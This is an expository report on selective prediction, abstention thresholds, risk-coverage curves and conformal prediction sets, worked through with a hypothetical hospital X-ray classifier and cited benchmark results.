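# Selective prediction and abstention: error targets, confidence and the size of prediction sets

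## What it means for a system to abstain or to answer with a set

Selective prediction is the study, within machine learning and statistics, of systems that may leave some inputs unanswered. An ordinary classifier returns one label for every input, even when it does little better than chance. A selective system can abstain, which means giving no answer because the answer may be wrong. A related technique responds to every input with a set of candidate answers, ideally small for an easy case and large for a hard one. Both techniques use a threshold to determine the output. The field is attractive because this threshold can carry a guarantee, such as "at most 5% of the answers are wrong", that depends on a condition about the data but not on any condition about the model.

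### The ingredients

A *predictor* is any rule that turns an input into an answer. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". A *loss* is a number for how bad an answer turned out to be. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The owner of the inbox might prefer to assign a loss of 10 to a job offer lost in the spam folder and 1 to an advert that gets through. A *confidence score* is a number that the system attaches to each answer to rank answers from most to least trustworthy. It doesn't have to be a probability. The filter might attach 0.99 to its verdict on a lottery scam and 0.6 to its verdict on a newsletter.

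A *calibration set* is a batch of labelled examples that were not used in training, such as 500 emails that the owner sorted by hand after the filter was finished. Training examples are unsuitable because a model usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it has learned from. Comparing the filter's output with the 500 hand labels shows how often it is wrong at each score, and those error rates are used to set the threshold.

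The comparison carries over to the next email only if the 500 calibration emails and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since dealing one ace makes another less likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the usual one of independence. If the emails are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new email's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 positions when all the scores are ranked. The condition fails if spammers change their wording the week after the owner finishes sorting.

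### Selective predictors and prediction sets

From here on, this report uses a made-up example. A hospital has a classifier that assigns each X-ray one of five possible findings. The classifier is wrong on 20% of images when it must always answer. The hospital also has 1,000 labelled calibration images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective predictor as a pair (f, g), where f is the predictor and g decides whether to use it:

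(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "don't know" if g(x) = 0.

Usually g just compares the confidence score with a threshold and equals 1 when the score is at least that high. Two numbers then describe the pair. The *answer rate* is E[g(X)], the share of inputs that get an answer. The *selective risk* is the average loss among the answered inputs,

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)],

where ℓ is the loss and Y the true label. Say the hospital picks a threshold at which the classifier answers 700 of the 1,000 calibration images and gets 35 of them wrong. The answer rate is 70% and the selective risk, measured on those images, is 35/700, or 5%. Dividing the 35 mistakes by all 1,000 images would give a more flattering 3.5%, but that figure counts every abstention as a success.

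*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons a classifier may be likely to err on an image. An image is ambiguous if, for example, a shadow fits two findings about equally well, and more training data of the same kind may not help. An image is novel if it looks unlike anything in the training data, such as a child's X-ray for a model trained on adults. A filter that only measures how far an image lies from the training data can catch novelty but will miss the ambiguous shadow.

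A *prediction set* C(x) is a set of candidate answers, here some subset of the five findings. Its *set coverage* is the probability that it contains the true answer, P(Y ∈ C(X)). The usual aim is to keep this probability at or above 1 − α, where α is an error level the user picks. The set might contain one finding for a clear image and four for a murky one. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) considers a diagnostic use in which the doctor sets aside the diagnoses outside the set and tests for those inside it.

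The word "coverage" has two meanings in this literature. Researchers on selective prediction use it for the share of inputs that get an answer, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) still does. Researchers on prediction sets use it for the probability that the set contains the truth. "90% coverage" could therefore mean that the X-ray classifier answers 900 images in 1,000, with an unknown number of mistakes, or that its sets contain the true finding for 900 images in 1,000, with an unknown number of candidates in each. Raising the share of answered inputs usually increases errors, while raising the probability that the set contains the truth reduces them. The terms "answer rate" and "set coverage" distinguish the two meanings.

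### What the user trades

A user of these methods chooses a *loss level* α, the highest average loss they will accept, and often also a *confidence*, 1 − δ. The confidence is needed because the 1,000 calibration images are only one of many possible samples, and if they happen to be unusually easy, the threshold will be too lax. Bates and colleagues say that a method controls the risk at (α, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the average loss on future cases is at most α. They suggest thinking of δ as about 10%. With that δ and an α of 5%, if many hospitals each followed the procedure with their own 1,000 images, at least about nine in ten would end up with a true average loss of 5% or less. The remaining hospitals would exceed 5%, and might see no sign of this in their data. This confidence applies to the whole procedure and is separate from the confidence score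 on a single X-ray.

Limiting a system's errors can make it less informative, because it answers less often or returns larger sets. Bates and colleagues note that a stricter loss level and a less accurate classifier each lead to larger sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the effect on answer rate with an image classifier that was about 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a confidence of 99.9%, the system could answer 96% of the test images with a loss level of 5%, and 79% with a loss level of 1%.

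Informativeness has to be a target too, because the other two are trivial to meet without it. A system can avoid all mistakes among its answers by never answering, and it can always include the right finding by returning all five for every X-ray. (The method of Bates and colleagues assumes that a set this large is available, with zero risk, so that its search for a safe size always finds one.) A system can even reach exactly 90% set coverage without using the image, by returning all five findings with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, but its output tells the radiologist nothing about any patient. A hospital therefore can't judge whether a system is useful from an error guarantee without an answer rate or a typical set size.

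### Refusals and calibrated probabilities

Abstention in this sense differs from refusing a request because the answer would be harmful. A language model asked "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" cannot know the dose, because the owner left out the dog's weight. The example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models abstain on such questions and distinguishes these cases from refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright.

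*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" more loosely, to mean any refusal to answer a query, whether because the question has no good answer, the model is not confident enough, or answering would conflict with human values. This definition is reasonable for surveying what chatbots do, but it fits error guarantees poorly. A chatbot that declines to explain how to build a bomb may be able to explain it correctly, and no threshold on its chance of being wrong would then make it decline. Wen and colleagues grant that alignment with human values is hard to model through confidence. A count of abstentions that includes refusals based on values can rise without any fall in wrong answers.

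The distinction is not perfectly clear even in *AbstentionBench*, which also includes subjective questions, where the right answer depends on the person's point of view. Those questions have no agreed label to check an answer against, so there is no error rate to bound.

Calibration of probabilities is a separate matter, despite sharing a name with the calibration set. A model's probabilities are calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are right, and likewise for every other value. Abstention at a chosen answer rate depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The X-ray classifier is right 80% of the time, so if it assigned 0.8 to every answer, its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which images to leave unanswered. If instead its scores ranked the images well and were then all halved, the probabilities would be badly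 off, but the classifier would answer the same images once the threshold was halved too. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the general point that a recalibration preserving the order of the scores does not change the accuracy at any answer rate.

### Origins

Prediction sets are an older idea than abstention. Bates and colleagues trace them at least to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which are built to contain, for instance, 90% of future points with probability 99%. In an early report, Proschan credits a 1941 result by the statistician Wilks and distinguishes intervals that contain a given share of the population on average from intervals that contain at least that share in a stated fraction of samples. Abstention came from work on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using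 decision functions*, studied characters corrupted by worn printing and noisy devices, and one of his aims was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets with a guaranteed average error rate, dates from the late 1990s. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013), in *Learning by Transduction*, which first appeared in 1998, modified the support-vector machine, a popular classifier of the day, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it.

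### The safety argument in five premises

Hendrickx and colleagues list three intended benefits of a reject option: better performance on the cases the model answers, more trust from users, and less work for people, who handle only the few cases it rejects. The claim that abstention makes a deployed system safer is stronger than any of these and requires roughly the following premises.

1. The confidence score separates likely errors from correct answers.
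2. The bound computed from the calibration data is valid.
3. The bounded quantity is the one that does harm, for the people concerned.
4. Future cases resemble the calibration cases.
5. Whoever receives the set or the unanswered case does better with it than the model's own guess would have done.

**Thus:** the system does less harm than it would if it always answered.

If the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, the guarantee can still hold, but the system answers less often. Rabanser and Papernot give the upper limit for a classifier with overall accuracy a. Its best possible accuracy at answer rate c is 100% as long as c is at most a, and a/c beyond that. The X-ray classifier has a = 0.8, so even a perfect score could let it answer only about 84% of images at a selective risk of 5% (0.8 divided by 0.95). Real scores fall between this limit and the case of a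 score no better than chance, where the error stays at 20% whatever the threshold and the system can meet the 5% target only by never answering.

The validity of the bound can be proved, and this looks like the firmest of the five premises. It can still fail through carelessness. If a team tries many thresholds on the same 1,000 images and keeps the one it likes best, the simplest theorems no longer guarantee the bound. The guarantee then depends on a calculation that corrects for the extra tries, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's does.

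No proof establishes that future cases will resemble the calibration cases. Bates and colleagues point out that the model's training data may come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration data and the future cases share one. A hospital could therefore buy a classifier trained abroad and calibrate it on its own patients. But if it replaces its scanner a year later, its 1,000 calibration images may no longer represent the new ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention under such changes, including on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As the shift in the data grew, selective accuracy fell further below its upper bound.

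The premise about harm assumes a choice of loss and a choice of how to average it. In a brain-scan example from Bates and colleagues, missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan has a loss of 0.1, whereas a plain error rate would treat the two alike. The basic guarantees are *marginal*, which means that they hold on average over all inputs and may fail for a particular group. For example, the selective risk can be 5% overall but 3% for nine-tenths of the answered patients and 23% for the remaining tenth.

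The last premise is that someone will handle the cases on which the classifier abstains. In the hospital's case, it abstains on 300 of the 1,000 calibration images. If it answered them all, it would make about 200 mistakes, 35 on the 700 images it now answers and about 165 on the other 300. If a radiologist reads those 300 and gets 60 wrong, the total falls from 200 mistakes to 95. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to its driver, which helps only if the driver is awake. Similarly, if the 300 X-rays sit unread in a queue, about 135 patients whose X-rays the classifier would have read correctly get no reading.

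## Which inputs to leave unanswered

### Chow's rule

The choice between answering and abstaining is simplest when every outcome has a price. Say a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d, a number between 0 and 1. For an input x, let p(x) be the probability that the most probable answer is right. Giving that answer costs 1 − p(x) on average, and abstaining always costs d. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

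1 − p(x) ≤ d, which is the same as p(x) ≥ 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule. The choice for one input doesn't change the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each input gives the lowest possible average loss.

Suppose the hospital's classifier reads ten X-rays, and its top finding is right with probability 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.45. If d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 and the classifier answers the first five. It expects to make 0.22 mistakes on those, and the five abstentions add 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.72. Answering all ten would give an expected loss of 1.82. If d = 0.3, perhaps because the hospital has few radiologists, the threshold falls to 0.7 and the classifier answers eight. The expected loss is then 1.47, with 0.87 from mistakes and 0.6 from the two abstentions. Once d reaches 0.8, the classifier never needs to abstain,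 because the most probable of five findings always has a probability of at least 0.2.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for when some mistakes are worse than others. For each input, the classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds d, the loss from abstaining. Suppose an X-ray has an 8% chance of showing a collapsed lung and a 92% chance of being normal, and that a missed collapse has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.8 for answering "normal" and 0.92 for answering "collapsed lung". If d is 0.5, the classifier should abstain, even though "normal" is 92% probable. If both mistakes had a loss of 1, a probability of 50% would be enough to answer.

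### Targets in place of prices

In many applications the cost of a rejection, d, is hard to quantify, an objection that El-Yaniv and Wiener raised in 2010 and that Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019) recount in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's self-driving car example, it is hard to put a meaningful number on handing control to the driver. Franc and colleagues add that the costs of an error and a rejection may be in different units. In the hospital, a mistake harms a patient's health, while an abstention takes up a radiologist's time. The objection is weaker when both costs are in money. In payment fraud, which Yildirim and colleagues also study, a $50 investigation makes no sense for a $5 transaction, however uncertain the classifier is.

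Researchers have replaced the penalty for abstaining with a target in two ways. *Bounded improvement* fixes the highest acceptable selective risk and maximises the answer rate. *Bounded abstention* fixes the lowest acceptable answer rate and minimises the selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that could use either to score loan applications. The bank can fix the answer rate if it knows how many applications its staff can review. If it knows instead how many mistakes it can tolerate, it can fix the risk and learn how many staff it needs.

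Franc and colleagues proved that the cost model and the two target models have the same kind of optimal strategy if the true probabilities are known. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives it if that loss is below a threshold, and abstains if the loss is above it. For inputs exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose randomly whether to answer, with a fixed probability. The models differ only in what determines the threshold, which equals d in the cost model and depends on the whole mix of inputs in the target models.

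The error threshold for a single input can be much higher than the target for the average, because easier inputs compensate for harder ones. If we treat the ten X-rays as ten equally common types of image, the five easiest types have an average error of 4.4%, which is below a target of 5% wrong answers. The sixth type has a 15% chance of error, three times the target, and always answering it would raise the average to 6.2%. The best strategy is to answer that type 30% of the time, which brings the average to exactly 5%.

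Chow's rule with d = 0.15 permits the same strategy. A hospital that sets a 5% target therefore treats an abstention as 0.15 times as bad as a mistake, whether or not anyone there would defend that figure. The implied d also changes with the mix of images. Suppose the hospital starts to receive ten more types of image, each as common as the existing types and with a 1% chance of error. The same 5% target now lets the classifier always answer the type with a 22% chance of error, and the implied d rises to 0.28. Patients with difficult images would get more automatic readings, and less reliable ones, because other patients' images were easy. A fixed d wouldn't have this effect, which is a reason to attempt a rough estimate of d even when a target seems more convenient.

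Outside such examples, the true probabilities are unknown, so a team has to choose the threshold from labelled cases. A guarantee on the selective risk then needs an extra margin for sampling error.

### The risk-coverage curve

The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against the answer rate, or "coverage", for every possible threshold. To draw it, we sort the labelled test cases from the highest confidence score to the lowest. We let the classifier answer only the first case, then the first two, and so on, and record the share of wrong answers each time. Here are the ten X-rays again, with the probabilities as scores and a made-up outcome for each reading.

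| Images answered | Score of the last one | Was it right? | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.94 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.91 | no | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.78 | yes | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.72 | yes | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.60 | no | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.45 | yes | 100% | 20% |

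If the hospital wants a selective risk of at most 15% on these images, it can answer eight of them. Answering eight instead of five also lowers the risk from 20% to 12.5%. The expected risk can't fall as more images are answered if they are ranked from lowest to highest true chance of error, because each further answer is at least as likely to be wrong as those before it. A dip on real data comes from a poor ranking or, with only ten images, from luck.

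The area under the curve (AURC) reduces it to one number, the average of the selective risks in the last column:

AURC = (1/n) · Σᵢ (mistakes among the i highest-scored cases) / i, for i from 1 to n.

The area for the ten images is 0.106, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen answer rate. An oracle that ranked both mistakes last would give 0.031, and a random order would give 0.2 on average.

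### Why a single number can mislead

Rabanser and Papernot review several complaints about such summaries, including that the area rewards classifiers that are accurate to begin with. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of images, with a score no better than chance, has an expected area of 0.10. This is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.106 of the X-ray classifier, whose score is somewhat informative. Subtracting the oracle's area corrects for this, giving the X-ray classifier an excess of 0.075 and the other classifier about 0.09.

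Some researchers prefer the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It equals 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. But a score with a better AUROC can have a worse risk-coverage curve. For example, of two other scores for the same ten readings, score A might put the two mistakes in sixth and seventh place, and score B might put them in fourth and tenth. Score B then has the higher AUROC (0.69 against 0.63), but score A has the lower, and so better, area under the risk-coverage curve (0.112 against 0.120).

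The two measures disagree because the ordinary area weights mistakes near the top of the ranking heavily. With ten cases, a mistake in first place adds about 29 times as much to the area as a mistake in last place. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed a different measure, the AUGRC. Rabanser and Papernot describe it as multiplying the accuracy at each answer rate by the answer rate itself. Applied to errors, this multiplication turns the selective risk into the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. A mistake in first place then counts ten times as much as one in last place, and score B does better.

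For a hospital choosing which score to buy, the curve near its planned answer rate is a better guide than either area, because an area averages over answer rates that the hospital will never use. Score A is better if the hospital plans to answer half of the images, since it gives no mistakes and score B gives one in every five answers. Score B is better if the hospital plans to answer 90%, since it gives one mistake in every nine answers and score A gives two. The areas are more useful to researchers, who compare methods without a particular user in mind.

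### Ranking without probabilities

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order, so it leaves the whole risk-coverage curve unchanged. Franc and colleagues show that the optimal strategies also depend only on this order. They call a score *proper* if an input with a lower expected loss always gets a lower uncertainty score. Any proper score can replace the expected loss, provided the threshold is adjusted to match.

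Calibrated probabilities do matter if someone fixes the threshold in advance. With d = 0.1, Chow's rule requires a probability of at least 0.9. If the hospital squared every score in the table and kept that threshold, the classifier would answer three images instead of five.

Calibration can also change how inputs rank by confidence, which may explain some contradictory results. Rabanser and Papernot cite one group that found calibration could harm abstention and another that found temperature scaling could improve it. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It never changes which finding is most probable within an image, but it can change which of two images has the higher top probability. For example, one image might have probabilities of 60% and 40% for two findings and almost nothing for the others, while another has 55%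 for one finding and 15% for each of three others. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The top probability rises to 69% for the first image and 82% for the second, so the second now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot find that in practice such rescaling rarely alters the ranking much, and that larger gains require a score with more information about each input.

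Even a perfect score has limits. Rabanser and Papernot split the gap between a real classifier and an oracle into five parts:

- noise in the labels, which no classifier can predict;
- a model too simple for the task;
- ranking error;
- the chance variation of a finite test set;
- leftover problems such as poor training or a shift in the data.

The ranking error at answer rate c is the classifier's accuracy on the fraction c of inputs where it is most likely to be right, minus its accuracy on the inputs it actually answers. This is the part that a better score can remove. If the ten probabilities above are exact, the ranking error is already zero, but the area would still average about 0.07 over many such batches, well above the oracle's. The oracle uses the actual outcome of each ambiguous case, which no score computed from the image can contain.

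### Scores from a trained network

Most neural classifiers produce a score that can be used to rank inputs. Their last step, the *softmax*, turns the raw outputs into one positive number for each possible label, and these numbers sum to 1. The largest is called the *softmax response*. It can be high for mistakes as well as for correct answers, which is a more serious worry for ranking than critics' objection to reading it as a probability.

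*Monte Carlo dropout* estimates how stable a network's answer is. Dropout switches off a random part of the network, usually during training to prevent overfitting. Here it stays on after training, and the network processes the same image many times. The more the output for the top label varies between runs, the lower the confidence score. This requires considerable computation, since a good estimate can take hundreds of runs per image.

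In their 2017 experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv found almost no difference between softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Softmax response was clearly better on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. With 60% of the images answered, the top label was wrong for about 10% of those selected by softmax response and more than 20% of those selected by Monte Carlo dropout. The network was VGG-16, a 2014 design, so these error rates are out of date. The comparison still matters because softmax response did better with less computation, even though Monte Carlo dropout had a more elaborate statistical justification.

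An *ensemble* trains several networks from different random starting points. To score its answers, one can average the members' softmax responses or measure how spread out their predictions are, on the view that disagreement indicates uncertainty. Both methods require training every member, which Geifman and El-Yaniv considered too computationally demanding for deep networks in 2017.

### Training the classifier to abstain

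All of these scores come from networks whose training assumed that they would answer everything. A student who may choose five of ten exam questions could do better by studying five topics well, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, applied the same reasoning to a network. SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head f gives the label. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to use the label. The auxiliary head h also predicts the label, but only during training. The training loss is

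L = w · [ r(f, g) + λ · max(0, c − φ)² ] + (1 − w) · r(h).

In this formula, r(f, g) is the selective risk on the training examples, with each example weighted by its value of g, φ is the average value of g, and c is the answer rate the user wants. The squared term adds a penalty if φ falls below c and is zero otherwise. With the λ of 32 that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, an average of 0.7 against a target of 0.8 adds 0.32 to the bracket. Without the penalty, the network could lower its risk by selecting almost nothing.

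The last term, r(h), is the ordinary loss of the auxiliary head over all training examples, and w was 0.5. This term forces the shared body to keep learning from every example. Without it, the network could ignore the examples it rejects from the start of training. It would then settle on a favoured subset before it had learned useful features, and would tend to overfit the wrong subset.

On CIFAR-10, with 80% of images answered, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for the softmax response and 1.08% for Monte Carlo dropout. With 95% answered, the error rates were 4.16%, 4.55% and 4.58%. The relative improvement over the softmax response ranged from about 9% to 24%, but at an 80% answer rate SelectiveNet made only about two fewer mistakes per thousand answers. SelectiveNet also requires training a separate network for each target answer rate.

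A threshold set on the training images can miss the target answer rate. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the softmax threshold this way with a target of 75%, the network answered only 64% of the test images. SelectiveNet, with its built-in threshold, answered 80%. Setting the threshold on fresh images brings the rate closer to the target, and the images need no labels because the answer rate depends only on the scores. With n fresh images, the true answer rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 images and a δ of 10%, that is about 4 percentage points. A target for the selective risk takes more work to meet because it requires labels.

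### Better selection or a better classifier

SelectiveNet's advantage could come from its selection head or from a prediction head that has learned to classify better. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) favour the second explanation in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They attribute the results of the leading methods to a classifier that generalises better, and argue that the best selection score comes from the classifier itself. They train a network like SelectiveNet, ignore its selection head afterwards and rank the images by the softmax response, and they report significantly better results. Their explanation is plausible given the gap that Rabanser and Papernot analyse, because when the score is the softmax response, a classifier closer to the true probabilities tends to make fewer mistakes and also to rank them better.

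Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables, at seven target answer rates from 70% to 99%. Earlier comparisons had covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. Within each dataset, all methods used the same network architecture. The main measure was relative error, a method's selective error divided by that of a rule that always predicts the most common class. The ensemble with averaged softmax responses ranked first at every answer rate, but at each rate at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it.

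The plain softmax response was among the best methods. On the datasets with more than two classes and a target answer rate of 70%, its relative error was 0.127, against 0.117 for the ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble made about 8% fewer errors but needed roughly ten times the training. The extra training may be worthwhile where mistakes are serious, but a single ordinary network provided most of the benefit of abstaining.

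The benchmark partly supports Feng and colleagues. SelectiveNet fell significantly behind the best methods at one or more answer rates when it used its own selection head, but not when it used the softmax response. Similarly, ensembles did better with averaged softmax responses than with a score based on the spread of the predictions. But a network trained in the ordinary way did about as well as the specially trained ones, so these results also show little sign of the better classifier that was supposed to explain their success. SelectiveNet with an additional training term from Feng and colleagues fell behind even with the softmax response.

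Two methods from Franc and colleagues did surprisingly badly in the benchmark. They train a separate model to estimate where the classifier will err, and in theory they recover the correct ranking given unlimited data. On the datasets with more than two classes, one of them had a relative error of 0.256 at targets of both 99% and 70%, so leaving almost a third of the inputs unanswered did not reduce its relative error. This may be partly because the method trains its classifier on only half of the training data and uses the rest for the error model.

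In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues trained each method once per dataset and resampled only the test cases, so the results don't show how much a method's performance varies between training runs. The benchmark also doesn't cover text, audio or datasets with more than about 300,000 cases.

A ranking by error also doesn't show which inputs go unanswered. On seven datasets with a rare class, 11 of the 18 methods answered so few cases from that class at the 70% target that its share of the answered cases was less than half its share of all cases. No method abstained consistently across the datasets on images of random noise, which a classifier should never answer. The ensemble scored by spread answered 22% of the noise images on average, and the ensemble scored by softmax response answered 35%. Softmax response was therefore worse at recognising inputs unlike the training data, although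 it was better at finding ordinary mistakes.

### When the answer is a number

A regression model, which predicts a number instead of a label, has no softmax response. One substitute is the width of a prediction interval, with the model abstaining when the interval is wide. A model that estimates a child's bone age as 8 to 14 years seems less certain than one that estimates 10 to 11. Rubi and Katz (2026) argue in *Selective Prediction Intervals* that this rule often rejects the wrong inputs. A wider interval is more likely to contain the truth, so if the aim is to avoid intervals that miss, the rule rejects many that don't.

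The SelPI system extends SelectiveNet. It learns an interval, a single estimate inside it and two selection heads in one training process. One head learns to reject inputs whose interval is likely to miss the true value, and the other learns to reject inputs whose estimate is likely to be at the wrong end of the interval. SelPI answers only if both heads accept. If each head accepts 85% of inputs, SelPI answers at least 70%, because the heads together reject at most 30%.

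Across 18 tabular datasets, interval width had a median AUROC of 0.38 for detecting misses, which is worse than chance. The selection head trained for that purpose reached 0.79. Rubi and Katz then held the predictor fixed and compared ways of choosing which inputs to answer. They scored each interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the truth. Learned selection beat the width rule on all 18 datasets and closed a median of 87% of the gap to an oracle. At an answer rate of about 70%, it accepted intervals that were 9% wider at the median, but 5.4% of them missed the truth, compared with 11.3% under the width rule.

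Holding the predictor fixed addresses the doubt that Feng and colleagues raised about classifiers, since any difference must come from the selection. Joint training also mattered, as results were a median of 5.6% worse when Rubi and Katz added a selection head to an already trained network. The contrast with classification probably arises because training a classifier already produces a score for how likely its answer is to be right, while an interval's width measures something else. Disagreement within an ensemble was no substitute either, and for errors in the single estimate it did worse than width on 18 of 20 datasets.

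The advantage shrinks when the noise is about equally large for all inputs, because there is then little basis for choosing which ones to answer. SelPI did worse than SelectiveNet in a test that estimated people's ages from photographs, with an average error of 7.6 years against 6.3 at similar answer rates. All of these results come from SelPI's inventors, and SelectiveNet did better in its own inventors' tests than in the later benchmark. SelPI's intervals have no guaranteed error rate on the inputs it answers, because selecting those inputs breaks the exchangeability that the standard guarantee for prediction sets requires.

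## Prediction sets with an error rate guaranteed on average

### Split conformal prediction

The standard guarantee for prediction sets comes from *split conformal prediction*, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002. "Split" refers to holding the calibration set back from training. The method needs a *score function* s(x, y) that measures how badly a label y fits an input x, so a higher score means a worse fit, unlike a confidence score. For the hospital's X-ray classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability it assigns to a finding, so a finding with a probability of 0.7 has a score of 0.3.

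Suppose the hospital wants its sets to contain the true finding at least 90% of the time, so α = 0.1. It follows four steps:

1. Compute the score of the true finding for each of the n = 1,000 calibration images.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so this is the 901st score. Call it q.
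4. For a new image, compute the score of each of the five findings, and include every finding whose score is at most q.

If the 901st score is 0.85, for example, each set contains all the findings with a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability. If no scores tie, the score of the new image's true finding is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions when ranked with the 1,000 calibration scores. The set contains the true finding exactly when this score is at most q, which happens when it takes one of the first 901 positions. The probability of this is 901/1,001, just over 90%, and ties can only raise it. Setting q to the 900th calibration score would have given 900/1,001, just under 90%.

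This argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly and the calibration set is small. But with only eight calibration images, step 3 would require the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the hospital would have to include all five findings every time.

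The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. A hospital has only one calibration set, so its true set coverage may be somewhat below 90%. Limiting the chance of this requires a confidence level, 1 − δ. The guarantee also depends on new images resembling the calibration images.

### What determines the size of the sets

A more accurate classifier usually gives smaller sets, because it gives the true findings higher probabilities and therefore lower scores. If the hospital buys a better one, the 901st score might fall from 0.85 to 0.6. A finding would then need a probability of at least 0.4 to be included, so no set could contain more than two findings. A classifier that gives each of the five findings a probability of 0.2 produces only tied scores, so every set contains all five.

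Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score function the most important decision in implementing the method. A score drawn at random would still give 90% set coverage, but the sets would contain 4.5 of the five findings on average.

With the score used so far, the set contains every finding whose probability reaches a threshold. *Adaptive prediction sets*, which Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed in 2020, instead use the ranking of the findings within each image. In a simple version, a finding's score is the total probability of all the findings ranked above it. The most probable finding has a score of 0, so it is always in the set. The set then grows in order of probability until its total probability exceeds q. The original version also adds a random fraction of the finding's own probability to its score.

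Suppose that q is 0.85 for the class-probability score and 0.75 for the adaptive score, and that the classifier's probabilities are exact. The two methods give these sets for an easy and an ambiguous image:

| | Easy image | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the five findings | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.14, 0.10, 0.08 |
| Set from thresholding the class probability | 1 finding | 2 findings |
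| Chance that this set contains the truth | 96% | 68% |
| Adaptive prediction set | 1 finding | 3 findings |
| Chance that this set contains the truth | 96% | 82% |

Both methods can reach 90% across all images, because the adaptive method includes fewer findings for some other images. For example, if an image's top two findings have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.17, thresholding includes both but the adaptive method includes only the first.

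If the probabilities are exact, thresholding them gives the smallest average set size for a given set coverage. Each finding adds 1 to the size of a set and its own probability to the coverage, so including the most probable findings across all images reaches 90% with the fewest findings. The sets are smaller partly because they leave out findings on difficult images, where an extra finding adds little coverage. The two-finding set for the ambiguous image has only 68% coverage, so a radiologist who takes "90%" to apply to it would be badly misled. The adaptive set is a better choice if radiologists will mainly use the sets for difficult images, although its 82% coverage is also below 90%.

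When the answer is a number, the score function determines the shape of the interval. For a model that estimates bone age, the simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. If the 901st smallest error is 1.5 years, every child gets an interval of 1.5 years on either side of the estimate, however clear the X-ray is. Dividing the error by the model's estimate of its typical error, σ(x), gives an interval of f(x) ± q·σ(x). With q = 2, a child with σ = 0.4 gets ±0.8 years, and a child with σ = 1.5 gets ±3 years.

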